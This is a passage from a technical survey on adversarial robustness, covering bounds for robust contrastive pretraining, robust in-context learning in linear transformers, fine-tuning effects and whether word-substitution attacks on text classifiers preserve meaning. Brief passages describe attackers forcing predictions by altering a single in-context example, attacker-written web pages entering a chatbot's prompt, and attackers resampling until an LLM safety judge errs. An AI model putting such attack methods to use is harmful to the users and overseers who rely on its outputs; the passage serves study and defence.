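| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but so did many that did not. The loss bound is looser still. In the first row, the longest weight vector has length 4.4, so the bound allows the loss to rise by $2\times4.4\times0.98\approx8.6$, but it rose by only 0.74. Across the six rows, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the actual rise. Nern and colleagues found $s$ by running an attack on the encoder. Such an attack can miss the largest movement, so these figures do not certify any image.

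The average $s$ is more useful as a warning. For the ImageNet encoder, it was 1.27 on ImageNet's own images and 2.75 on Intel Image, where robustness carried over well. It was far higher on the other two datasets, where robustness mostly disappeared. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the change in the data, since the small images had to be enlarged to ImageNet's size. A developer could compute the average $s$ on unlabelled images before training a classifier.

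### A distance that survives rescaling

*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (Nguyen, Lim and Torr, 2022) avoids the scaling problem by making the representation random. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each image, and the classifier receives a random draw from it. The paper measures how far a perturbation moves the representation by the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed distributions. If both have the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction and their means are $m$ apart, the divergence is $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Shrinking the means and the spread by the same factor leaves the divergence unchanged. Shrinking only the means lowers it, but also makes different images harder to tell apart, which raises the clean loss.

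Let $K$ be the divergence under the worst perturbation, averaged over images. For any later task on the same images whose loss never exceeds $M$,

$$\text{adversarial loss}\le\text{clean loss}+M\sqrt{K/2}.$$

The bound holds because $\sqrt{K/2}$ limits how much probability the perturbation can shift from one set of representations to another, and each unit of shifted probability changes the average loss by at most $M$. $K$ involves no labels, so pretraining can minimise it directly. The bound also covers multiclass classification and regression.

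The bound is still loose. A two-class classifier that gives each class a probability of at least 0.05 has $M\approx3$. If $K=0.02$, the bound adds 0.3 to the loss, so a clean loss of 0.2 means an adversarial loss of at most 0.5. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, so this guarantees only that the robust error is below about 72%. At $K=2$, the added term equals $M$ and the bound is vacuous.

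### From the contrastive loss to later tasks

The results so far apply to any encoder, however it was trained. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, asked instead whether a low adversarial contrastive loss leads to robust classifiers. They assume that every image belongs to a hidden class. A positive pair consists of two images drawn independently from one class, and a negative example comes from a class drawn afresh. With one negative per pair, their Theorem 8 is

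$$\tilde L_{\text{task}}(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-q}\Big(\tilde L_{\text{con}}(f)-q\,\ell(0)\Big)+\frac{1}{1-q}\,AG_M.$$

- $\tilde L_{\text{task}}$ is the adversarial loss of the best linear classifier, averaged over all two-class tasks made from the hidden classes.
- $\hat f$ is the encoder with the lowest adversarial contrastive loss on $M$ training examples, and $f$ is any encoder of the same design.
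- $\tilde L_{\text{con}}(f)$ is the expected value of $\ell\big(f(x')\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)$ for the worst $x'$ in the perturbation set of $x$, where $x^+$ is the positive and $x^-$ the negative.
- $q$ is the collision probability, the chance that the negative comes from the same class as the pair.
- $\ell$ is a convex loss such as the hinge or logistic loss, and $\ell(0)=1$ for both.
- $AG_M$ allows for the difference between the training examples and the full distribution.

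The first part of the bound follows from the convexity of $\ell$. Because $\ell$ is convex, replacing the positive and negative representations with their class means, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, can only lower the loss. If the two classes differ, the result is the loss of a linear classifier that uses the class means as its weights. If they are the same, the means cancel and the loss is $\ell(0)$. The contrastive loss is therefore at least $(1-q)$ times the average task loss plus $q\,\ell(0)$, and rearranging gives the bound.

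With ten equally likely classes, $q=10\times0.1^2=0.1$. If the adversarial contrastive loss is 0.4 and we ignore $AG_M$, the average task loss is at most $(0.4-0.1)/0.9\approx0.33$. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 1 under either loss function, so the average robust error is at most 33%. At a contrastive loss of 0.55, this bound rises to 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

The assumption about positive pairs is the hardest to defend. RoCL and similar methods make a pair from two crops of one photograph, whereas the theorem assumes two separate photographs of the same kind of thing, such as cats. Nobody can reliably collect such pairs without labels. Two crops are also easier to match because a model can use shortcuts such as a shared background, so the training loss can be much lower than the loss in the theorem.

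Perturbing only $x$ weakens the argument less, because an attacker who later targets the classifier also changes the input but not the class means. A method such as ACL, which attacks both views, would have a worst-case loss at least as high, so the bound would still hold but would be looser.

The average error across tasks can be low even if the representation fails completely on some of them. Ten classes give 45 pairs, so the average robust error could be 10% even if the error were 100% on four pairs, one of which might be cats versus dogs. The theorem also doesn't apply to tasks that separate images within the same hidden class, such as deciding whether a photograph was taken outdoors.

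For deep networks, $AG_M$ is the largest obstacle. Zou and Liu's upper bound on it for fully connected networks contains the square of the product of the layers' norms. Ten layers with norms of 2 contribute a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, and with 50,000 examples, dividing by $\sqrt{M}$ reduces the bound only by a factor of about 224. We can avoid this term by measuring the trained encoder's contrastive loss on fresh data, but we would still need pairs of the right kind and the true worst-case perturbations.

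Zou and Liu tested the practical advice that follows from their bounds. On CIFAR-10, penalising large weights while training a network with only three layers raised accuracy under PGD with $\varepsilon=0.01$ from 67.67% to 69.25% at the best setting. Comparing each image with the average of several positives and several negatives, which tightens the bound, also helped.

### Clean loss and a global divergence

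Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, make the same assumption about hidden classes but derive a bound from the clean contrastive loss:

$$\tilde L_{\text{task}}\;\le\;\sqrt{L_{\text{con}}+A}\;\Big(1+\max_a\sqrt{D(q^a,q)}\Big).$$

Here $\tilde L_{\text{task}}$ is the average square root of the cross-entropy under attack, and $A$ is a correction that depends on the number and weight of the negatives. $q$ is the distribution of representations of all clean images, $q^a$ is the distribution for all images under an attack $a$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. The bound suggests lowering the clean contrastive loss while keeping the two distributions close.

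But $D$ compares the two collections as wholes and does not track where each image's representation moved. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and an attack moves every cat's representation to where the clean dogs are and every dog's to where the clean cats are. The two distributions would be identical, so $D$ would be zero, yet every answer would be wrong. Attacking only the cats would give the largest divergence, which is 1, so the second factor would be only 2. The bound therefore also needs the premise that a given representation indicates the same label whether or not the image was attacked, which is false when an attack succeeds.

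A second bound uses the adversarial contrastive loss, as Zou and Liu's does, and adds another divergence multiplied by $1/\tau+e^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. This factor is 9.4 at $\tau=0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\tau=0.1$, so at low temperatures even a tiny divergence makes the bound too large to be useful.

Tran and colleagues' training method adds the clean contrastive loss to the adversarial one. It also trains a second network to tell clean representations from attacked ones, and trains the encoder to make the two hard to distinguish. Finally, it favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the clean loss. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary linear layer, the method reached 85.08% natural accuracy and 38.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 76.35% and 34.23% for their reproduction of RoCL. Most of the gain seems to come from the clean loss, since a version with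 only the two contrastive losses scored 40.91% under PGD, compared with 41.69% for the full method.

The CIFAR-10 encoders were also transferred to STL-10. Natural accuracy there was 12 points higher than RoCL's, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.2 points higher, at 24.61%, so a better representation for the new task added little robustness.

### Why an encoder might pass on robustness

Unlike these bounds, *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, limited to two-layer networks, of what adversarial training changes inside an encoder. In its model, each input contains a few active features out of many possible ones. Ordinary training can produce hidden units that each respond to a mixture of features. An active feature then switches on units that also respond to inactive ones, which lets an attacker affect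 the output through features that are not in the input. Adversarial training tends to produce units that respond to one feature each.

Xing and colleagues proved that when pretraining separates the features perfectly, ordinary training on a later task is enough to make the model robust on that task. For example, suppose 100 possible features each have a weight of 1 in the correct answer, and four are active. If each unit responds to one feature, the effect of a small attack is proportional to $\sqrt4=2$. If the units mix features so much that all the units switch on, the effect is proportional to $\sqrt{100}=10$. Xing and colleagues found the same separation in contrastive learning, where attacks on negative pairs produce it.

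*Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) proves that, for two-layer linear networks, adversarial training improves transfer only if the data have some special structure, such as sparsity or signals that are stronger in some tasks than in others.

### Learning a robust classifier from the prompt

A language model can also learn a new task from worked examples in its prompt, without a separately trained classifier. In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) asked whether a model could learn a robust classifier this way from clean examples alone. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different positions in the input. Ordinary attention passes its weights through a nonlinear function called softmax. Kumano and colleagues studied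 a very simple transformer with linear attention, which omits softmax and so makes proofs easier.

The prompt contains $N$ clean vectors with their labels, $+1$ or $-1$, followed by an unlabelled query. The adversary may change each number in the query by up to $\varepsilon$. In every pretraining task, one feature equals the label and the others agree with it only weakly. The strong feature differs between tasks, so the model has to find it from the examples.

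Kumano and colleagues worked out the best weights for a one-layer model. After ordinary pretraining, the model adds up all the query's features with equal weight. After adversarial pretraining with a suitable $\varepsilon$, it weights each feature by how strongly that feature agrees with the labels in the examples.

Suppose a new task has 10 strong features of size 1 and 90 weak ones of size 0.1, all with the same sign as the label, and an adversary can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.2$. If every feature has weight 1, a query with the label $+1$ scores $10+9=19$. The adversary can lower this by $100\times0.2=20$, which flips the answer. If the strong features have weight 1 and the weak ones have weight 0.1, the score is $10+0.9=10.9$, and the adversary can lower it by only $(10+9)\times0.2=3.8$, which is too little to flip the answer.

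Let $\alpha$ be the size of the strong features and $\beta$ the size of the weak ones. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable to attacks of size $\beta$ when the ratio of the number of weak features to strong ones reaches $\alpha/\beta$. The adversarially pretrained model becomes vulnerable only when that ratio reaches $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. With $\alpha=160/255$ and $\beta=8/255$, these thresholds are 20 and 400.

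The method fails if the training adversary is too strong, because the best weights are then all zero and the model gives the same output for every query. This is a limit of the one-layer model, since taking the sign of the largest feature would solve the pretraining tasks robustly.

On real images, the benefit varied by dataset. Kumano and colleagues tested every pair of classes in three datasets. On MNIST, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered natural accuracy from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 21% to only 34% and lowered natural accuracy from 68% to 64%.

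Their theorems also limit only the average margin (the score multiplied by the label), which can be good even when many predictions are wrong. For example, if the margin is $+10$ on 20% of queries and $-1$ on the rest, the average is $+1.2$ but the error is 80%.

### Reaching the lowest possible robust error

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a stronger result about the robust error itself, for linear transformers with many layers. Each input is a vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, multiplied by its label, and then rotated. All tasks share $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but each has its own random rotation, which the model must infer from the clean examples in the prompt. The adversary may move the query by a fixed $\ell_2$ distance smaller than the length of $\mu$.

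For these tasks, the best robust classifier is known. If the features are independent before the rotation, with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\lambda_i$, it gives each feature the weight

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is zero without an adversary and grows with the distance the adversary may move the query. Without an adversary, a weak feature can have a large weight if it varies little. As $\kappa$ grows, the weights depend more on the means.

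Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The adversary may move the query by 0.51, which corresponds to $\kappa=1$:

| Classifier | Weights | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 1 and 10 | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Best with the adversary | 0.50 and 0.10 | 15.4% | 30.9% |

The first classifier relies heavily on the second feature, which the adversary can easily reverse. No classifier can have a robust error below 30.9% in this example, and reaching that minimum almost doubles the natural error.

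Kumano proved that an adversarially pretrained transformer approaches the lowest possible robust error on every task in this family, including tasks absent from pretraining. With $T$ pretraining tasks and $N$ examples in each prompt, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T+1/N$, up to a constant. The proof requires at least $r$ layers, where $r$ is the number of distinct variances among the features with nonzero mean. Each layer applies the covariance of the examples once more, so $L$ layers can combine $\mu,\Sigma\mu,\ldots,\Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. The best weights are a combination of the first $r$ of these vectors.

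Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap whenever there is an adversary and $r$ is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The gap disappears if all the variances are equal, because the best weights then point in the same direction with or without an adversary. The loss of natural accuracy can also persist with unlimited data. To come within the same fixed distance of the lowest possible error, ordinary prediction needs one example in the prompt, while robust prediction needs a number that grows like $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

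Unlike the contrastive bounds, this theorem covers every task in a stated family and gives the exact limit of the robust error. But its pretraining uses labels, so the theorem does not show that label-free training can achieve the same result. It also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. Kumano proved that a continuous form of gradient descent reaches this optimum, but only for two layers and $r\le2$, when a single weight matrix is trained.

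In simulations with 100 features, 1,000 pretraining tasks and 1,000 examples per prompt, ordinary pretraining gave 98.4% natural accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy. Adversarial pretraining lowered natural accuracy to 94.0% but raised robust accuracy to 77.6%. With 10 examples per prompt, the robust accuracies were much closer, at 63.5% for ordinary pretraining and 67.8% for adversarial pretraining.

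### How far this is from a real language model

Linear attention makes the output a linear function of the query, so the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Ordinary transformers have softmax attention and other nonlinear layers, so finding the worst perturbation requires a hard search that PGD only approximates. Kumano therefore also tested a six-layer transformer with ordinary attention on pairs of image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered natural accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but natural accuracy fell by ten points.

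These results suggest that the effect does not depend on linear attention, but the test was far from normal use. The model received each image as a compressed list of 256 or 512 numbers, and the attack changed those numbers instead of the pixels. Each task had only two classes, with 50 examples of each in the prompt. Language tasks differ by much more than a rotation, and sentences are not drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Kumano leaves open whether robust pretraining is useful at the scale of modern models.

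Both theories also assume that the examples in the prompt are clean. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer linear transformers that learn to predict a number, and proves that an attacker can force any prediction by replacing a single example. Such a model in effect averages $y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$ over the examples. With 40 examples, if one has $x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}=2$, raising its label by 20 raises the prediction by 1, and the attacker can change the label by any amount.

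Larger GPT-2-style transformers were vulnerable too. Adversarial training on altered examples made them much more robust, even when the attacker altered more examples than in training. A chatbot's prompt may include web pages or documents that an attacker wrote, so protecting only the query would leave the chatbot exposed.

### What fine-tuning can undo

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a value of $s$ measured beforehand no longer applies. Nern and colleagues compared training only a linear layer with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy:

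| Encoder | New task | Linear layer only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

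Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 added 23 points of natural accuracy but removed almost all the robustness, and the average $s$ rose from 0.98 to 8.93. The ImageNet encoder's representations of the small images, however, were fragile before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made them more robust. Freezing an encoder therefore preserves robustness only if the encoder is already robust on the new images.

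*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) likewise reports that, among standard ways of adapting a robust model, training only a linear layer preserves robustness best. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), robustness rose with accuracy early in fine-tuning, then fell as training continued. Methods that changed the attention layers balanced accuracy and robustness better than updating every weight or training only the last layer.

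Developers can instead use adversarial training during fine-tuning, but they usually have to start from a non-robust encoder because robust pretraining is uncommon and takes a lot of compute. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) shows that adversarial fine-tuning from such an encoder can end with accuracy close to random guessing. Under the full-strength attack, the model starts learning the new task only late in training. Varying the permitted perturbation size during training gave a better balance of natural and robust accuracy.

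## What counts as a small change to a text

The norm ball that adversarial training uses for images has no obvious counterpart for text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different images can look the same, but two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. (Invisible Unicode characters are an exception, but software can strip them out.)

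Morris and colleagues define an adversarial text as one that fools the model and also meets constraints on up to four things: its meaning, its grammar, its overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect that someone altered it. The attacker's aim determines which constraints matter. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who share an illegal PDF already know that someone altered the file, so it can look odd. If $C_1,\dots,C_n$ are the constraints, the perturbation set of $x$ is

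$$B(x)=\{x' : C_1(x,x'),\dots,C_n(x,x')\text{ all hold}\}.$$

A program can measure the overlap between two texts exactly by counting changed characters, but nobody has an exact test for whether they mean the same thing. In practice, researchers use a substitute that is easier to compute.

### Five perturbation sets

- A character-edit set contains every text at most $k$ edits away from $x$, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The smallest number of edits between two texts is their edit distance.
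- A word-substitution set starts from a list of alternatives for each word. It contains every sentence that keeps each word or replaces it with one from its list.
- A paraphrase set contains every text with the same meaning as $x$, whatever its words or their order.
- An insertion set contains $x$ with up to $m$ extra tokens, either anywhere or only at the end.
- The unrestricted set contains every text that the model accepts, however little it resembles $x$.

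Balls around embeddings are another option, but almost none of their points correspond to a text. The table compares the five sets for a sentence of 20 words and 100 characters, with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens:

| Set | Size | Who checks the meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | About 5,300 texts with one edit, over ten million with two | Nobody; the method relies on readers to undo the typos | Synonyms: "film" to "movie" takes five edits |
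| Word substitutions, five alternatives per word | $6^{20}\approx3.7\times10^{15}$ | Whoever made the lists, once per word and not per sentence | New word orders, longer or shorter phrasings |
| Paraphrases | No exact count | A reader or a model, for each text | Typos and meaningless strings |
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | About $3.5\times10^{89}$ | Usually nobody, since the original words remain | Any change to the original words |
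| Any text of up to 100 tokens | About $5\times10^{447}$ | Nobody; the text need not keep any meaning | Nothing up to that length |

The word-substitution set grows so fast because the choices multiply. Each of the 20 words can stay or change to one of five alternatives, so each word has six options and there are about $3.7\times10^{15}$ possible sentences. A computer that scored a million sentences a second would need 116 years to score them all, and one more word would multiply that by six. Real attacks often start with longer lists. TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, considers the 50 nearest neighbours of each word, which would allow $51^{20}\approx1.4\times10^{34}$ sentences before any filtering. Limiting the number of changed words makes the set much smaller. With five alternatives per word and at most two changes, it contains 4,851 sentences.

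The unrestricted set makes no sense for an ordinary classifier. Any text would count as a perturbation of any other, so only a classifier that gives every text the same label could be consistent. The set is useful when the requirement concerns only the output, for example that a chatbot must never give instructions for making a weapon, whatever the user types.

### Changes that the definitions get wrong

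Changing one character in "The film is now worth seeing" can turn "now" into "not" and reverse the verdict. A spelling checker will not flag the change, because "not" is a word. Allowing only changes that produce non-words would not solve the problem, because "nox" is one edit from both "now" and "not". The sentence with "nox" therefore belongs to the perturbation sets of two sentences with opposite labels, and any classifier must get it wrong for one of them. Such cases seem to be uncommon. *HotFlip* (2017), which introduced an attack that changes single characters, found in a human study that these changes rarely altered the meaning of a sentence. It describes word changes as much more likely to do so.

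Inserting "not" into "The film is worth seeing" reverses its meaning with one added word, or four added characters counting the space. An insertion set that allows any word anywhere therefore contains the negation of almost every sentence. A word-substitution set cannot add words, but it can still allow a reversal if whoever made its lists carelessly included "never" as a substitute for "always".

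Synonym lists made by an algorithm often include opposites, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts. "The acting was ___" can end in "good" or "bad", so a model that learns from context gives the two words similar vectors. Counter-fitting partly fixes this by adjusting the vectors to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well the similarity of counter-fitted vectors separates true synonyms from other words, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The vectors scored 0.98 when the other words were opposites, but only 0.63 when they were synonyms of the wrong sense.

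Attacks that replace words with synonyms often pick a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. WordNet, a dictionary database that many attacks use, lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend". "Urge" fits when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not when a reviewer writes "I highly recommend it". *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives the example of "isis shooting" becoming "isis filming". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions by PWWS, an attack that takes its alternatives from WordNet. Only 20% matched the sense of the original word, and 75% were synonyms of a different sense.

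Some attacks also compare an encoder's representations of the original and altered sentences as wholes. Chiang and Lee found that this check hardly helps. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms, since most of the words still matched. The score usually stayed above 0.8 even after several random substitutions, and attacks often set the threshold for accepting a change at about 0.85 or lower.

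Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, includes one in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". This should not change the answer of a classifier that sorts texts by topic, but it should change the answer of one that judges sentiment. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but Morris and colleagues note that it changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

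When we train a classifier, a change to the text only needs to preserve the label, which is easier than preserving the whole meaning. We can't use this standard in self-supervised pretraining because we don't yet know the later tasks. An encoder that learned to represent "amateurish" and "enthusiastic" identically might be excellent for classifying topics but useless for classifying sentiment.

### Whether published attacks preserve meaning

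Attacks that use automatic filters sometimes produce strange texts. In one film review, TextFooler changed "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which is arguably the correct label for the altered text.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both well below 4, the score for "agree". A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the texts overall, including phrases that people rarely write, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

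*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported much better results. Judges rated each pair of sentences as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average scores were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for a test of logical inference. Morris and colleagues argue that asking about similarity inflates such scores, because readers may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning.

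Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people single substitutions with a few words of context. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label whole reviews as positive or negative. Four attacks appear in both studies:

| Attack | Source of alternatives | Substitutions rated above "somewhat agree" (Hauser and colleagues) | Reviews that readers labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
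|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, but their percentages differ widely. Readers identified the original label of 86% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, not significantly below the 89% for unaltered reviews, even though most of TextFooler's substitutions failed to preserve meaning. One poor synonym often leaves a review's verdict clear. Readers did little better than guessing on the reviews altered by BAE.

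Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks in their study do not preserve meaning. They call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If each substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack with three substitutions has a chance of $0.24^3$, or 1.4%. This assumes that the substitutions are independent, which they argue makes their estimate too generous to the attacks. Their standard is appropriate for a paraphrase but too strict for a sentiment label.

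Across the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested, readers labelled 72% of the attacked reviews correctly. Not all of the 28% they got wrong should count against the attacks, since they also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews. Readers thought a computer had changed 60% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones.

Stricter filters help, but they leave few successful attacks. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between sentences to 0.98, and rejected any text in which the grammar checker found a new error. The results for attacks on BERT were:

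| Dataset | Meaning score before | Meaning score after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The grammar filter misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, the filter's checker reported only about one error per sentence. They found this kind of mistake, such as a verb with the wrong ending, in many texts from the stricter attack. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers noticed new errors in 41% of attacked texts, while the checker found errors in only 18%.

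These results mean that many reported success rates overstate how fragile text classifiers are, but valid attacks exist. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people change words in a review and see the classifier's response after each attempt. The participants produced many attacks that kept the review's meaning. Their texts were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but the participants needed far fewer attempts.

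### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to check the meaning instead. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave ChatGPT and three English teachers the same attacked news titles and the same question, whether the meaning survived, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Attack | Teachers | ChatGPT |
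|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT also rated BAE the best of the three attacks, but it scored every attack higher than the teachers did. A filter that accepted anything above 3.5 would accept BAE's average text using ChatGPT's scores and reject it using the teachers'. The teachers' preference for BAE contradicts the two earlier studies, which ranked it last. The question the teachers were asked may explain part of this difference, because a title with one badly chosen word can still seem mostly unchanged as a whole.

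Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, also used a language model to check labels when they compared five attacks that see only the classifier's answer and not its confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews but only 61% to 66% of the attacked ones. Ten volunteers labelled 63% to 70% of a different sample correctly. The similar scores suggest that the attacks had changed or obscured the sentiment, and that GPT-4o was not simply making the same mistakes as the classifier.

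GPT-4o labeled longer texts more accurately after the attacks. The IMDB reviews average 215 words, about ten times as many as in MR, and for four of the five attacks GPT-4o labeled 89% to 92% of the altered reviews correctly, close to its 93% on the originals. A long review usually states its verdict several times, so a few bad substitutions are less likely to hide it.

Judges can also check freer rewrites, for which no word list exists. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-written text, used 36 kinds of attack. GPT-4o rated how well the rewrites preserved meaning, with scores from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Three people checked 300 pairs of original and rewritten texts and confirmed that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and stayed on topic. However, a rewrite can stay on topic and still change the meaning, for example by negating a review.

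A judge that is usually right can still fail against an adversary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attackers may generate many candidates until a judge of harmful outputs makes a mistake. The same applies to judges of meaning. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of the texts whose label has changed, and an attack proposes 200 such texts for one review. About four will pass, and a classifier that labels them correctly will appear to have failed. The search for the most damaging text therefore tends to find the judge's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

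### The TRADES proof for a finite set of sentences

The TRADES bound on the robust error also holds when $B(x)$ is a finite set of texts that contains $x$. As before, $f(x)$ is the classifier's score and $Y$ is the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$.

Robust error splits into natural error and boundary error provided only that $B(x)$ contains the original text $x$. If the rules required at least one word to change, $B(x)$ would exclude $x$, and a model could be wrong on $x$ but right on every text in $B(x)$. Natural and boundary error could then add up to more than the robust error.

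The bound on the excess natural error involves only clean texts, so it does not depend on $B(x)$. It requires a measurable score function, but every function on texts is measurable because the set of possible texts is countable.

An image can change smoothly until it reaches the decision boundary, where the score is zero, but a text changes in jumps and may cross the boundary without ever scoring exactly zero. The proof still works for the boundary error because Zhang and colleagues define closeness to the boundary by a change of sign, requiring only that some $x'$ in $B(x)$ satisfy $f(x')f(x)\le0$.

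The last step replaces the count of such inputs with the surrogate loss $\phi$, which must be at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative. The four losses listed earlier still meet this condition, but the logistic loss does so only with base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, its value at zero is about 0.69, so the penalty for a barely changed answer could be smaller than the error it is supposed to bound.

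Suppose "a good film" has a score of 2 and its perturbation set also contains "a fine film" with 1.5 and "a decent film" with $-0.2$. Multiplying each text's score by the score of "a good film" gives 4, 3 and $-0.4$. With the hinge loss and $\lambda=1$, the losses are 0, 0 and 1.4. The maximum, 1.4, is greater than the 0-1 loss of 1 for "a decent film", the only text that changes the answer.

A finite set has an advantage over a ball, because a computer can find the true maximum by scoring every member. This is practical for the 4,851 sentences with at most two changed words, at least when testing a model, but impossible for the $6^{20}$ sentences with any number of changed words.

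PGD cannot search a set of texts, but a gradient can still suggest which word or character to replace, as in HotFlip. The attack must then make the whole replacement and test the result. TextFooler needs only about 77 classifier predictions per MR review. Like PGD on images, such a search may miss the worst case, so it gives no guarantee. Certification methods for text avoid this by computing an upper limit on the worst-case loss without listing every sentence.

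### When a member of the set changes the label

If "a bad film" is in the perturbation set of "a good film", the theorem remains true, but a correct answer on "a bad film" counts as a mistake in the robust error.

This can affect most sentences even if the word lists are very good. Suppose each alternative has only a 1% chance of changing the label, independently of the others. A 20-word sentence with five alternatives for each word has 100 alternatives, so the chance that none of them changes the label is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The other 63% of sentences have at least one alternative that changes the label, so a classifier that labelled every text correctly would have a robust error of at least 63%. Human studies that report average quality can easily miss this, because robust error depends on the worst member of each set.

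Training on such sets can make the classifier worse. Suppose "a good film" and "a bad film" are equally common in the training data, and each is in the other's perturbation set. With the hinge loss and $\lambda=1$, a classifier that gives both texts a score of $+1$ has an average ordinary loss of 1 and a consistency term of 0, so its TRADES objective is 1. A classifier that labels both correctly gives them scores with opposite signs, which makes the consistency term greater than 1 for each text, and its objective is always above 1.5. Minimising the objective therefore favours the classifier that labels both texts positive. Mądry-style training causes the same problem more directly, because it trains the model to label "a bad film" as positive.

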